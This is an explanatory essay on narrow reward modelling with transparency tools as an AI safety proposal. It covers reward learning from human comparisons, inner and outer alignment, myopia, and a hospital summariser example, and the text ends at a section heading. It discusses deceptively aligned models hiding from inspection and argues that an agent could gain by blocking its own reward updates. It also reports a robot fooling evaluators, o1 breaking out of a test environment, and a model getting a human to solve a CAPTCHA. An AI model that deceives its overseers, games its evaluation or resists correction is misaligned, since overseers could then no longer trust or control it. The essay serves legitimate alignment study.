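# Narrow reward modelling with transparency tools as a route to safe AI

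## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Narrow reward modelling with transparency tools is a proposal for building an advanced AI system that people could trust on one bounded task. Developers would train two neural networks together. The first, the reward model, would learn from human judgements to score the actions of the second, the agent. The agent would learn to do the task in ways that score highly, and to halt in situations unlike those it trained on. People would also use transparency tools to check inside both networks for signs of trouble, rather than relying only on how they behave.

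Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, combined these ideas in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). The combination is the seventh of the eleven proposals, all of which assume that advanced AI will come from machine learning broadly like that of 2020. Hubinger cautions that he chose which version of each approach to analyse, and that the people behind the approach might not endorse that version. This caution matters here because the reward-learning half comes from an earlier research programme with wider ambitions.

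### Learning a reward from feedback

That programme comes from the AI laboratory DeepMind. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from a gap in reinforcement learning, the method in which an agent tries actions, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts its behaviour to receive more of it. In an Atari game, the reward is the score. There is no such score for answering emails well, let alone for running a business, but a user can more or less recognise good work.

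So they proposed to learn the reward too. In their formal setting the agent receives an observation and takes an action at each step, and its policy maps the history so far (all the earlier actions and observations) to a probability for each possible next action. In ordinary reinforcement learning somebody writes the reward function down. Here feedback supplies it, in a loop:

1. The agent acts in its environment and produces stretches of behaviour.
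2. The user judges some of them, for instance by choosing the better of two.
3. The reward model trains on those judgements until it can score behaviour that the user never looked at.
4. The agent trains on the reward model's scores. Its behaviour changes, and the new behaviour goes back to the user.

All of this runs concurrently so that the user can spot when the agent exploits the reward model and rate that behaviour poorly. In early experiments that Leike and colleagues cite, agents learned to exploit a reward model once its developers had frozen it. The reward model's score went up while the real game score plummeted.

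Because the reward is kept separate from the behaviour, the user doesn't have to judge every action or work out which early move led to a good result. The agent's learning algorithm works that out instead. If the agent misbehaves, the developers can check whether the reward model scored the behaviour wrongly or the agent failed to follow a sound score. They can also switch to a stronger learning algorithm later.

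The programme assumes that a network can learn users' intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. To justify the hope that a learned reward could capture everything the user cares about, Leike and colleagues argue that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended. If H is not empty, a trivial example is a function that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history belongs to H. An optimal agent under that reward stays within H with probability 1.

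This establishes only that there is a function to learn. In practice, a reward model may be too small to represent it, may need more feedback than anyone can provide, or may generalise badly, and the agent may end up far from optimal. The DeepMind group list these gaps themselves and say outright that nobody should read their paper as a plan that achieves alignment when executed.

### What Hubinger added

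Hubinger adopts the loop almost unchanged, but applies it to "some particular problem, domain, or environment". Leike's group also wanted to use agents trained on simple tasks to help the user evaluate harder ones, and to repeat this with progressively harder tasks until the method reached those that no unaided person could judge. Hubinger treats that recursive scheme as a separate proposal, the eighth on his list.

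Hubinger's second ingredient is a detector for unfamiliar states. He would train the agent to halt when a state is unfamiliar enough, because a network may generalise in ways nobody intended or checked when its inputs are out of distribution. Such inputs fall outside the training distribution, which is the range of situations the training examples come from and how often each kind occurs.

The third ingredient is transparency tools, which are methods for examining a network's internal workings and not just its outputs. Most researchers call the field interpretability. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, a later essay on related problems, uses the term for understanding and controlling an AI's internal cognition rather than its behaviour. In Hubinger's procedure, the human applies these tools to the reward model and gives feedback on what is happening inside it, then does the same with the agent.

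All of this had some precedent. Leike and colleagues had already suggested that a system might defer to a human operator on inputs unlike its training data, and they listed interpretability among five ways of establishing trust in an agent. They also allowed for optional feedback on the cognitive process behind an outcome, but expected this to be difficult if the agent was hard to interpret. Hubinger made such feedback a standing part of the procedure.

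Leike's group at DeepMind lists evaluating a neural network's internal activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input, among the tasks that people cannot do unaided. The group's solution is to have agents trained in earlier rounds help. The narrow version has no earlier rounds, so a person has to judge the same kind of object with tools but no assisting model. Good enough tools might make up the difference, but the narrow version would then depend almost entirely on them.

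According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), training on human preferences gives limited insight into whether a model has internalised the desired values or merely imitates aligned behaviour. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) makes the stronger claim that internal transparency should be a basic requirement for aligned systems. These are reasons to want transparency tools, but they don't establish that the tools work well enough.

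Hubinger also leaves it somewhat unclear what happens to the human's findings. He describes inspecting the agent as a "mulligan", a chance to discard a failed model and start over, but in his evaluation of the procedure he says that the feedback goes directly into training. These safeguards can fail in different ways. A model can become deceptive before a final inspection and then try to hide it. Feedback during training might prevent the deception from arising, but Hubinger notes in discussing a neighbouring proposal that training against an inspection can yield a model that passes without having the property the inspectors were looking for.

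### How the agent's goal can go wrong

Hubinger sorts the dangers under two headings, and a made-up case helps to keep them apart. Suppose the task is to summarise medical records.

Outer alignment concerns whether people would like the results if a model actually pursued its training objective. Suppose the reward model gives its best scores to fluent, confident summaries, including some that leave out an allergy. An agent that faithfully pursues the score will then write dangerous summaries.

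Inner alignment is about whether the trained model pursues the objective it was trained on. Even with a faultless reward model, the agent may learn to summarise first pages if the vital facts were on the first page of every training record. It would then score perfectly in training but fail when a record lists an allergy on page nine. Hubinger would class this as pseudo-alignment by proxy, because the agent has learned a stand-in that happened to coincide with the goal in training.

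Deceptive alignment is a worse kind of inner failure, in which the agent has an entirely different goal and writes good summaries because it expects good behaviour during training to serve that goal later. Its training behaviour may not reveal this. In the first of Hubinger's eleven proposals, people apply transparency tools to a finished model. He thinks it quite plausible that the tools would catch a proxy, but unlikely that they would catch deception, since a deceptive model might be actively trying to trick them.

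He therefore suggests looking for a property that rules out deception and is easier to recognise. He proposes myopia, which means that the agent ignores consequences beyond the current step, or beyond the current episode (one complete run at the task), when choosing its actions. Such an agent has no motive to behave well now for the sake of a payoff after training.

The idea depends on someone being able to tell a myopic network from a non-myopic one. When a reader of the forum version of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* asked Hubinger how that would work in practice, he replied that he hoped myopia would be fairly easy to verify, and guessed that it would be easier than verifying the absence of deception. He said nobody yet knew whether an algorithm could do the check or a human would have to.

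### Four questions and Hubinger's answers

Hubinger evaluates each of his eleven proposals on outer alignment, inner alignment and two kinds of competitiveness. He includes competitiveness because doing nothing would also be safe, in that it would cause no catastrophe itself, but it would not protect the world from everyone else's systems.

The proposal is outer aligned if, in the limit of training, the learned reward would be correct in every situation the agent treats as familiar. The reward need not be correct elsewhere, because the agent should halt there. The reward model's success therefore also depends on the quality of the detector. Hubinger finds it "very hard to determine one way or the other" whether the proposal meets this condition. The answer depends on how good the human's feedback is, how hard the detector is to train, whether the reward model starts optimising for an objective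 of its own, and whether the agent can fool the user into approving bad work.

One commenter on the forum version doubted that a proposal should be judged by its optimal policy in the limit. The commenter said that the optimal policy for any loss function (the quantity that training drives down) is arguably to hack the loss itself, and that such oddities may not matter for systems people can actually build. If so, a failure of outer alignment in Hubinger's sense is weaker evidence about any particular trained agent than it seems.

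Hubinger argues that inner alignment depends on whether a human, without help from the model, can use transparency tools to prevent deceptive or catastrophic behaviour from developing in either network. He suggests the human might verify that the reward model performs no optimisation and that the agent is myopic. The second check could restrict the method to tasks whose reward covers only the current step, which he considers a fairly serious limitation.

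A training procedure is competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. For this proposal, that depends on how efficiently reward modelling trains a system for a poorly defined task, compared with alternatives such as imitating human experts. In 2020 Hubinger thought this comparison quite uncertain, but he saw a major advantage in reward modelling needing only human feedback, which people may be able to give more easily and reliably than demonstrations of the task.

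A proposal is performance competitive if the finished system would do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. This proposal uses narrow value learning, which learns what people want on one task, whereas ambitious value learning would learn human values as a whole. Hubinger says that the proposal's performance competitiveness depends on whether truly general systems are practically feasible and economically necessary. If they are both, narrow value learning leaves most of the demand unmet.

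A commenter on the forum version wondered whether the two kinds of competitiveness are really the same, since spending more on training improves performance. The reply was that most training setups eventually stop improving. A method that levels off at low performance stays there whatever the budget, so it makes sense to keep the two questions separate.

### Tests and criticism since 2020

No one appears to have published an attempt to build or test the whole combination. The closest thing to a criticism of the whole proposal is an exchange of comments under the forum version. One reader graded all eleven proposals on two scales the reader had devised. The first was competitiveness at taking over the world, a rough measure of how powerful the resulting system would be, and the second was how much the reader would trust the system once it was operating in novel domains. Narrow reward modelling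 with transparency tools got "High" for power and "Medium" for trust. The two other proposals that got "High" for power both got lower grades for trust.

Another reader objected that this proposal felt like one of the least trustworthy on the list. It is one of the few without recursive safety checks, in which earlier models help to examine later ones, and it has no adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave and train it on them. The grader answered that recursion is more trouble than it is worth, because a selection process pushed to its limit yields things that score well but are bad. The same reader then conceded that the grade was favourable partly because the proposal's lack of detail left room for hope. "Narrow reward modelling" may conceal many unsolved problems, including how to model the real world and the people in it.

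The participants said these were gut feelings, but they do disagree about whether it is safer for a person to examine a fairly simple system alone or to have help from models that might themselves be faulty.

Other writers have examined the proposal's underlying assumption that inspection can find deception. In an essay on what interpretability research could do for Hubinger's four questions, Evan R. Murphy names inner alignment as the hardest, if one has to pick, and most of the essay's seven best-case scenarios for the research involve solving it to some degree. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* is less hopeful. It argues that even if models never hid their thoughts on purpose, errors in the best tools and superposition (a network's habit of packing many concepts into the same units) would prevent very confident conclusions. The essay still supports using interpretability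 as one safeguard among several, a smaller role than in Hubinger's proposal, which relies entirely on human inspection for inner alignment.

At least one part of the proposal, using interpretability during training, has commercial backers. *Intentional design*, an essay by Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, sets out a plan to shape what a model learns from each data point. Goodfire thinks many such attempts fail because they push against what the training process would otherwise teach the model. The essay describes the company's own programme, which is related only to Hubinger's third ingredient and includes no learned reward or halting rule.

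### The steps in order

Hubinger's account is brief, and several of its parts run at once. Laid out as work for somebody to do, it comes to this:

1. Choose one problem, domain or environment, bounded tightly enough that people can judge the work and the training can cover the situations that will arise.
2. Collect human feedback on the agent's behaviour and fit the reward model to it.
3. Inspect the reward model with transparency tools, and correct it where its internal workings look wrong.
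4. Train the agent against the learned reward while feedback continues. If the agent began as a general-purpose model, check as well that training on one task has not changed how it behaves on others; Hubinger does not mention this check.
5. Train the agent to halt when it meets a state too far from its training distribution.
6. Inspect the agent with the same kind of tools, looking for deception or for the myopia that would exclude it.
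7. Act on the findings: feed them back into training, or throw the model away and start again.

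## Choosing the task: what narrowness buys and costs

Hubinger's procedure starts with choosing a task. The choice determines how much the reward model must learn, who can judge the agent's work, and what the finished system can be used for. A narrow task should make the system safer, but it also makes the system less useful. Researchers have used "narrow" to mean two different things.

### Two definitions of narrow value learning

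Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, starts from the aim of building an AI that learns what a person wants and helps them get it. On an ambitious reading, the AI learns the person's preferences about the very long term. If the person died tomorrow, it could keep pursuing their goals. Over months or years, it might do things the person would never have chosen, because it judged that they better served the person's real goals.

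On the narrow reading, the AI learns the subgoals and instrumental values (things wanted as a means to something else) that the person is pursuing now. For example, it learns that someone wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or wants a software bug fixed without creating new ones. It may correct what the person would recognise as mistakes, but it doesn't take a wildly different course of action.

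Rohin Shah defines narrow value learning as learning to do what people want in some domain, without the expectation that the system will cope with novel circumstances. The system might model someone's preferences explicitly or simply copy an expert. The domain can be as small as which foods a person likes or as large as what they want from life. If it grows to cover every possible input, the result looks much like ambitious value learning.

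When a commenter pointed out that the definitions differ, Shah agreed, but said he thought of them as two ways of pointing at the same thing. That seems right for most everyday systems, but the definitions diverge for goals that apply across domains. Christiano's examples of instrumental goals that a machine might learn include acquiring resources and influence, and staying in effective control of one's AI systems. A machine that pursued those goals with all its ingenuity would be narrow in his sense, but it wouldn't be confined to a single domain.

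Hubinger's proposal ties the feedback, the training and the agent's operation to one domain, so it is narrow in Shah's sense. Christiano thinks narrow value learning could go much further than it first appears, partly because a machine could pursue far-reaching goals on people's behalf. That defence of its usefulness doesn't apply to an agent confined to one domain.

### An example: discharge letters at one hospital

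Suppose a hospital wants short summaries of its discharge letters, which doctors write when patients go home. It trains an agent to write the summaries and a reward model to score them. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| | Inside the task | Outside the task |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | Finished letters, typed in English on the hospital's own template | Scans, handwriting, other languages, letters from other hospitals |
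| Patients | Adults leaving the general medical and surgical wards | Children, maternity patients, psychiatric patients |
| What the agent reads | One letter | The patient's full record, earlier letters, the internet |
| What the agent does | Writes up to 200 words for the patient's family doctor | Advises on treatment, corrects the letter, sends anything to anyone |
| How long it runs | Until the summary is finished | Carrying anything over to the next letter |

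The reviewer is a hospital doctor with the letter and the summary side by side. She can judge:

- whether each diagnosis, drug, dose and allergy in the summary matches the letter;
- whether the summary leaves out something the family doctor needs;
- whether it adds anything that isn't in the letter;
- whether a busy reader would understand it.

She can't tell from the two documents whether the letter itself is right or whether the summary will help the patient. She also can't tell why the agent wrote what it did, which the transparency tools are meant to show.

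Leike and colleagues list features of a task that make alignment easier or harder. One is complexity, since a more complex task requires the agent to know more about what the user intends. Another is the agent's means of acting. An agent that controls a single robot arm is more constrained than one with a web browser. They also consider how many opportunities there are for unacceptable outcomes, which are fewer in choosing music than in cleaning a room. The hospital's task is narrow, since it is fairly simple and the agent can only write text, but a summary that drops an allergy could still kill someone.

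### Why a narrow task should be safer

Hubinger's condition for outer alignment requires the reward to be correct throughout D, the set of situations that the agent treats as familiar. A reward that is correct on a set is also correct on every part of it, so shrinking D can only make the condition easier to meet. For example, the hospital's reward model doesn't need to score summaries of children's letters correctly, as long as the agent stops when given such a letter.

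This is a real gain, but D is larger than it looks, because narrowing the range of letters does little to narrow the range of bad summaries. Even if the letters are all alike, the agent can answer each one with any text of up to 200 words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 10^800 texts of exactly 200 words. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and the reviewer will see a few thousand at most. Leike and colleagues want the reward model to be accurate on states the agent has never visited, partly so that it steers the agent away from bad ones.

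Narrowing the task also doesn't reduce the number of things that matter in each summary. Suppose a summary's quality depends on several attributes, such as how fully it covers diagnoses, drugs, follow-up and allergies, and that covering each one uses up words. Suppose also that the learned reward rises with every attribute except coverage of allergies, which doesn't affect it. Then the highest-scoring summary doesn't mention allergies, because the agent could raise the score of any summary that did by replacing those words with details that increase the reward.

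The same proof works for any number of attributes, whichever one the reward omits, so long as the attributes compete for the same limited resource and there is always more to gain on those the reward includes. It assumes that the agent reaches the optimum, which real agents generally don't. Still, it means that a narrow reward with one omission can fail just as a general reward can. The narrow task does offer a better chance of noticing the omission. A few doctors could list what a discharge summary has to contain, but it is hard to imagine anyone doing that for everything a general assistant might be asked to do.

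People should also be able to judge results on a narrow task more reliably. Leike and colleagues say that a person may be unable to evaluate an outcome directly because it is extremely technical, like machine code, or highly complex, like a corporate network, or because its effects are delayed, like those of a new gene in an ecosystem. A developer who is free to choose the task can avoid all of these problems, but choosing a small task may not be enough, since even a short routine in machine code can be hard to evaluate.

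Making the output smaller can make it harder to judge. Leike and colleagues assume that outcomes are easier to evaluate than to produce, but they make an exception for yes-or-no answers, which can take as much work to check as to find. If the hospital asked its agent whether each patient would be back within a month, the output would shrink from 200 words to one, but the reviewer would have to make the prediction herself before she could mark it. Leike and colleagues add that asking for an explanation restores the advantage, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. The summary is a good choice because the letter contains everything needed to check it.

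Hubinger's own argument for narrowness is that it reduces reliance on generalisation, which may be "shaky or even malign". Common methods of reward learning show why this helps, because they tend to give high reward to states from which a person expects good things to follow, even when nothing good has happened yet. In reinforcement learning terms, they confuse a state's reward with its value, which includes all the reward still to come.

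The hospital's reviewers might prefer summaries that open with the list of drugs, because family doctors then update prescriptions faster. The reward model learns to score that opening highly whether or not it helps the doctors. This does no harm while the doctors keep working the same way. Once they adopt software that reads the list automatically, the agent wastes the opening lines on a list the doctors no longer need there.

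A narrow learner doesn't detect such changes by default. Shah says someone has to actively keep it in line with what people want. He expects the usual problem to be a slight shift in priorities that causes compounding errors if nobody corrects it, rather than a sudden catastrophe. So with a narrow task, the reward doesn't have to generalise as far to new kinds of input, but the hospital still has to collect fresh feedback as its circumstances change.

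Leike and colleagues suggest, however, that alignment might be easier for agents that have learned to do broad real-world tasks well, if learning those tasks gives them concepts close to what users intend, such as cooperation and fairness. Teaching a reward using concepts the agent already has could take much less effort than teaching the concepts from scratch. A network trained only on discharge letters would have to learn from the reviewers' choices alone why a penicillin allergy matters more than the name of the ward.

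A developer can take a network with broad knowledge and train it on a bounded task, to try to get the benefits of both. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) offers machine translation as a model. A good translator needs to know about sport, technical subjects and human motives, and developers train translation systems on enormous general collections of text, but the system's job is still just to turn one string of characters into another. However, a network with broad knowledge has more ways to behave in situations the developers never checked. Training it on narrow bad behaviour can also make it misbehave on unrelated matters, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

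A narrow task also gives inspectors a much smaller claim to establish. For a general agent, they would need to show something like "this model won't try anything catastrophic in any situation". For the hospital's agent, they need to show that it composes its summaries from what is in the letter, stops when given other kinds of letter, and isn't working towards anything beyond the current summary. But if the hospital starts from a general-purpose model, inspectors must still search just as large a network, and most of what it contains has nothing to do with discharge letters.

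Hubinger's list includes a different kind of narrow system, STEM AI, which trains only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its main attraction is that a system that has never modelled people should be much worse at tricking them. Inspectors can't rely on this with narrow reward modelling, because the reward model represents what somebody approves of and the agent trains against it until it is good at getting approval.

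A bounded task does allow precautions that don't require insight into a network's internals. Drexler lists several: restricting the information a system receives, limiting the size of the model, training it on a focused curriculum, and restarting it from a saved copy so that it retains nothing between jobs. The hospital could take all of these precautions, and they would work even if the inspectors misread the network.

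### Whether a narrow goal can still make an agent resist correction

All of this assumes that an agent with a narrow goal will behave narrowly. Shah himself gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose an AI updates its estimate of the reward as feedback comes in, and always chooses the action that looks best by its current estimate. Disabling the updates would then look like a good plan, because all its later actions would serve the current estimate.

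Let r₁ be the agent's current reward estimate and r₂ its estimate after more feedback. If the agent allows the update, it will take a₂, the best action according to r₂. If it blocks the update, it will take a₁, the best action according to r₁. By definition, r₁(a₁) ≥ r₁(a₂). Judged by r₁, then, blocking the update never leads to a worse action, and it leads to a better one whenever the feedback would have changed the agent's choice. This is true however broad or narrow r₁ is.

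A commenter suggested three ways around this problem. Developers could design the agent's world model so that feedback lies outside the physical world, where the agent's actions can't affect it. They could teach the agent that people's disapproval of tampering outweighs whatever it would gain by tampering. Or they could weight each reward by the system's confidence that it is correct, so that the agent benefits from keeping the learning process running. Shah replied that he had been imagining the default design, that something along these lines seemed promising, and that uncertainty could definitely help.

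A separate realm for feedback seems the weakest idea, because it depends on the agent holding a false belief, which a capable agent may correct. Penalising tampering fits naturally with reward modelling. Leike and colleagues hoped that a correct learned reward would deal with a range of bad incentives, including incentives to prevent shutdown and disable monitoring, by punishing the resulting behaviour. But the reward model then has to detect tampering, including forms that no reviewer has ever seen.

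Drexler's more basic reply addresses the wider argument behind the worry, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues that a wide range of final goals would give an agent reason to preserve itself, protect its goals from change and acquire resources. Drexler points out that this range covers only goals of indefinite scope and duration. A translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, however much intelligence goes into the job, so pursuing longer-term subgoals would waste its resources.

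In the algebra, a₁ and a₂ are tomorrow's actions. If the hospital's agent cares only about the summary it is writing, tomorrow's actions add nothing to its score, so it gains nothing by blocking an update that will arrive after the summary is done. This is per-episode myopia, where each summary is an episode. The objection therefore applies to narrow agents that keep running while their reward changes, and the hospital can avoid much of it by keeping the job short. It still has to make sure that the agent cares about only one summary at a time, because the agent may have learned an objective that extends beyond the current summary even though the training objective doesn't.

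Short jobs can also have enormous subgoals. Drexler recalls AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking that a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess could benefit from turning every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery. *Tools want to become agents* makes a similar point about an AI whose only task is to find the best plan for somebody. The best plan uses that person's resources effectively, and those resources include the AI itself, which is smart and could perhaps improve itself. A good plan may therefore use the AI as an agent.

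These cases all demand the best possible result and set no limit on the means. Another of Drexler's examples, which is even worse, is a reinforcement-learning system that can read and write to the internet and has the goal of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. That goal fits in a sentence, but the system might pursue it by betting that a share price will fall and then crashing a power grid. By contrast, the agent in the hospital can only write 200 words that a doctor will read. If the developers gave it the patient's record, a web browser and a week to work, it would still summarise discharge letters, but most of the reasons for trusting it would be gone.

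### What narrow systems leave undone

Narrowness may make the proposal uncompetitive on performance, which Hubinger regards as potentially a major concern. If other developers build general systems because narrow ones can't do what people want, a trustworthy summariser of discharge letters won't protect anyone from those general systems.

How bad this is depends on what the developer wants the system for. Hubinger notes that purely technical work by STEM AI, such as protein folding, could bring huge economic benefits, and might put its developers far enough ahead to invest heavily in aligning other kinds of AI. The same might be true of narrow reward modelling if someone found a valuable enough task. He also says STEM AI is the only approach on his list that can't do alignment work, because it has to avoid modelling people. So the one task chosen for narrow reward modelling could, in principle,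 be a piece of alignment research, if reviewers could judge the results.

For the case that narrow systems could be enough, Hubinger refers his readers to Drexler, who claims that general agents offer "no compelling value". His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and each of these services breaks down into tasks.
2. No single service needs every ability that an AI could have.
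3. What people do need is the ability to obtain new services, and developing a service is itself a collection of tasks: working out the purpose, designing, testing, upgrading.
4. AI systems can take over those tasks too. A large enough collection of services, including the service of developing new ones, can then do whatever a general agent could do.

He adds that developers can test the parts of such a collection separately and have independent systems check one another's work. With a single general agent, all of the work happens inside one opaque system.

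Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the idea with Drexler several times, was sceptical of many of the conclusions in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). In a forum copy, *Comments on CAIS*, he argues that more powerful services are harder to make individually safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Hubinger's proposal faces both problems. The hospital's summariser seems safe because it is weak, but replacing all the work of a ward would take a great many such systems and something to coordinate them.

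Ngo still takes narrow systems seriously. He thinks an AI might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding the law as people do. If that happened in most professions, society could change massively before AI became dangerous in the way safety researchers usually discuss.

In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern claims that AIs that only do computation to support humans will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than AIs that act for themselves and learn how to learn. Defenders of general agents can use this argument, but it does little to weaken the case for narrow reward modelling. It applies to AIs that never act, whereas Hubinger's agent acts, and learns by reinforcement, within a single domain. The essay gives a hospital some reason to let its agent do more than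 write summaries, but it doesn't show that one agent should run the hospital, a bank and a law firm.

The development of large language models is better evidence, and it is mixed. Drexler had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services. When he reviewed his report about four years later, he acknowledged that a single general technology was now translating, summarising, writing code and answering medical questions. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them even though AI services had made them less valuable. But he observed that developers were still adapting general models to particular tasks through further training and instructions, which made the models perform better, cost less and behave more reliably. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful single agents were worth more.

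Drexler's original report contains an early sign of this. It describes a Google translation system that handled 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), no more than Google had needed for a single pair. Its results were slightly worse than those of the best single-pair systems, but "reasonably close".

Buyers may not be content with specialists. AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a book on the dangers of advanced AI. The page also says that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. It mentions OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA,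 a puzzle meant to keep machines out.

These are good examples of initiative in general models, and of demand for it. But a hospital would still have to test a general agent against a model trained to summarise letters, using its own letters and counting costs and errors, to find out which does it better. Drexler himself thinks it likely that somebody will build general agents unless others actively prevent it, and that a world full of AI services would make them easier to build.

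For a developer today, the practical option is probably to train a general model further on one task. This avoids much of the disadvantage of narrowness, since the model starts with English and a good deal of medical knowledge. It also weakens the safety argument, because the network is still general even though the task, the feedback and the agent's powers are narrow.

### The non-narrow version: recursive reward modelling

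The other way to get past the limits of a narrow task is to use assistants trained on narrow tasks to help people judge broader ones. Suppose the hospital now wants an agent that plans a patient's whole discharge, including drugs, follow-up visits and care at home. The reviewer can't judge such a plan by reading it, because its faults may take months to appear. In recursive reward modelling, developers would first train assistants for simpler jobs. One might look for dangerous combinations of drugs, another might compare the plan with the patient's letter, and a third might summarise the relevant guidelines. The reviewer would judge the plans with their help, a new reward model would learn from her judgements, and the planning agent would train against it. That agent could then help her judge work on an even harder task.

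Leike and colleagues compare this with logic. In ordinary reward modelling, the agent proposes a behaviour x and the user checks whether x is good, which resembles proving ∃x φ(x), "there is an x with property φ". With an assistant, the statement becomes ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), "there is an x such that φ holds for every y". For the hospital, that could mean a plan x that withstands every objection y. Each further round of assistants adds another alternation of "there is" and "for every". Mathematicians can write basically every statement they care about with a finite number of these alternations, so Leike and colleagues take the comparison as a sign that the method could work for a very general range of tasks.

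The drawback is that automated systems do more of the evaluation with each round, and the user fills in fewer of the details. She also has to divide each evaluation into parts without missing any, since the new agent may push a neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction, much as the best-scoring summary dropped the allergies. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the division while another looks for gaps in it.

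They leave open whether errors accumulate. As a toy calculation, suppose that each round multiplies the error it inherits by ρ and adds 1%, so that eₖ = ρeₖ₋₁ + 1%, starting from no error. If each round catches half of the mistakes it inherits, ρ is 0.5 and the total error never goes above 2%. If ρ is 1.2, the total reaches about 26% after ten rounds. Nobody knows the value of ρ for a real system, or whether a single number could describe how its errors accumulate. Developers using narrow reward modelling don't need to know, because they stop after the first round.

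Hubinger describes the recursive version as training a single model on a reward learned from a person who can consult that model. In the limit, this produces a tree of people consulting models trained on the judgements of other people consulting other models. He finds it hard to say what such a tree would do. It could produce ideas no human would, and learn long-term strategies that an agent trained for short-term approval would miss. He considers both possible performance advantages and possible dangers. If the models cared about more than the current episode, and each valued the final output differently, they might compete for control of the tree.

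The recursive version has the clear advantage of giving the person inspecting the model help. Hubinger thinks reward modelling may be better than imitation at producing models that can use transparency tools well. A hospital that stops at the summariser avoids the tree and its errors, but gives up that help.

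## Collecting human feedback and fitting the reward model

Once the hospital has settled on its task, it can start collecting its doctors' judgements and fitting the reward model to them. The procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The agent writes several summaries of one letter, with enough randomness for them to differ.
2. A reviewer sees the letter and two of the summaries. She picks the better one, calls it a tie, or says that she can't compare them.
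3. The developers set aside some letters with all of their comparisons, and fit the reward model to the rest.
4. They use the fitted model to choose which pairs the reviewer should see next.
5. They check how often the reward model agrees with the reviewer on the letters they set aside. Then they start again with the agent's newer summaries.

They should set aside whole letters for testing rather than individual pairs. Otherwise, the same letters would appear in both training and testing, and the reward model's agreement with the reviewer would look better than it is.

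### From a choice to a score

The reward model reads a letter with one summary and outputs a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects these scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reviewer's actual choice:

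loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 1.2 and summary B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts that the reviewer will prefer A with probability 0.69. If she does, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If she prefers B, which the model gave a probability of 0.31, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. Each answer pushes on the gap in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite answer, so the push is 0.31 towards a wider gap if she prefers A and 0.69 in the other direction if she prefers B. A tie counts as half a vote for each summary and pulls the two scores together.

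The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. It adds that the Bradley-Terry model is useful because it gives a simple loss, not because it captures every way preferences vary.

### The 2017 experiments

Researchers had learned rewards from comparisons before 2017, but on much simpler problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to deep networks. The paper's agents controlled simulated robots or played Atari games without access to the score. Contractors read one or two sentences about the task, then compared pairs of video clips lasting one or two seconds. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. Leike's later research programme, which Hubinger adapts, builds on the same method.

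| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most; beat training on the real score in Enduro, a driving game; never cleared the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900 | Consistent backflips, landing upright |
| A simulated robot moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned |
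| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed almost exactly level for much of the time, but changes of background confused the agent |

The last three behaviours are the most relevant to Hubinger's proposal because they had no ready-made reward. However, the evidence is weaker than the table may suggest, because the human results on the robot tasks and Atari games come from a single run per task, and the researchers themselves gave the feedback for two of the robot tasks and all three new behaviours.

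Two of their design choices carry over to the hospital. The first is the assumption that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is. Without this assumption, one careless click on a pair whose scores differ by 8 would produce a loss of about 8, and training would distort the network's scores to fit the mistake. With it, the loss from a single answer can't exceed −ln 0.05, or about 3.

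"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" collected comparisons throughout training. When all the comparisons were collected at the start instead, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. The hospital would therefore need to keep its reviewers comparing behaviour while the agent trains, rather than collect all the comparisons beforehand.

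OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the best-known failure from this work. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. The developers then solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

This is a small example of the agent tricking the user, which Hubinger lists among the threats to outer alignment. It doesn't require a deceptive agent. The reward model learned what the evaluators approved of, and the agent found a way to get their approval. Somebody had to notice that the hand was empty, because held-out comparisons wouldn't have exposed the problem. Evaluators looking through the same camera would have made the same mistake on those.

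### What to ask the reviewers for

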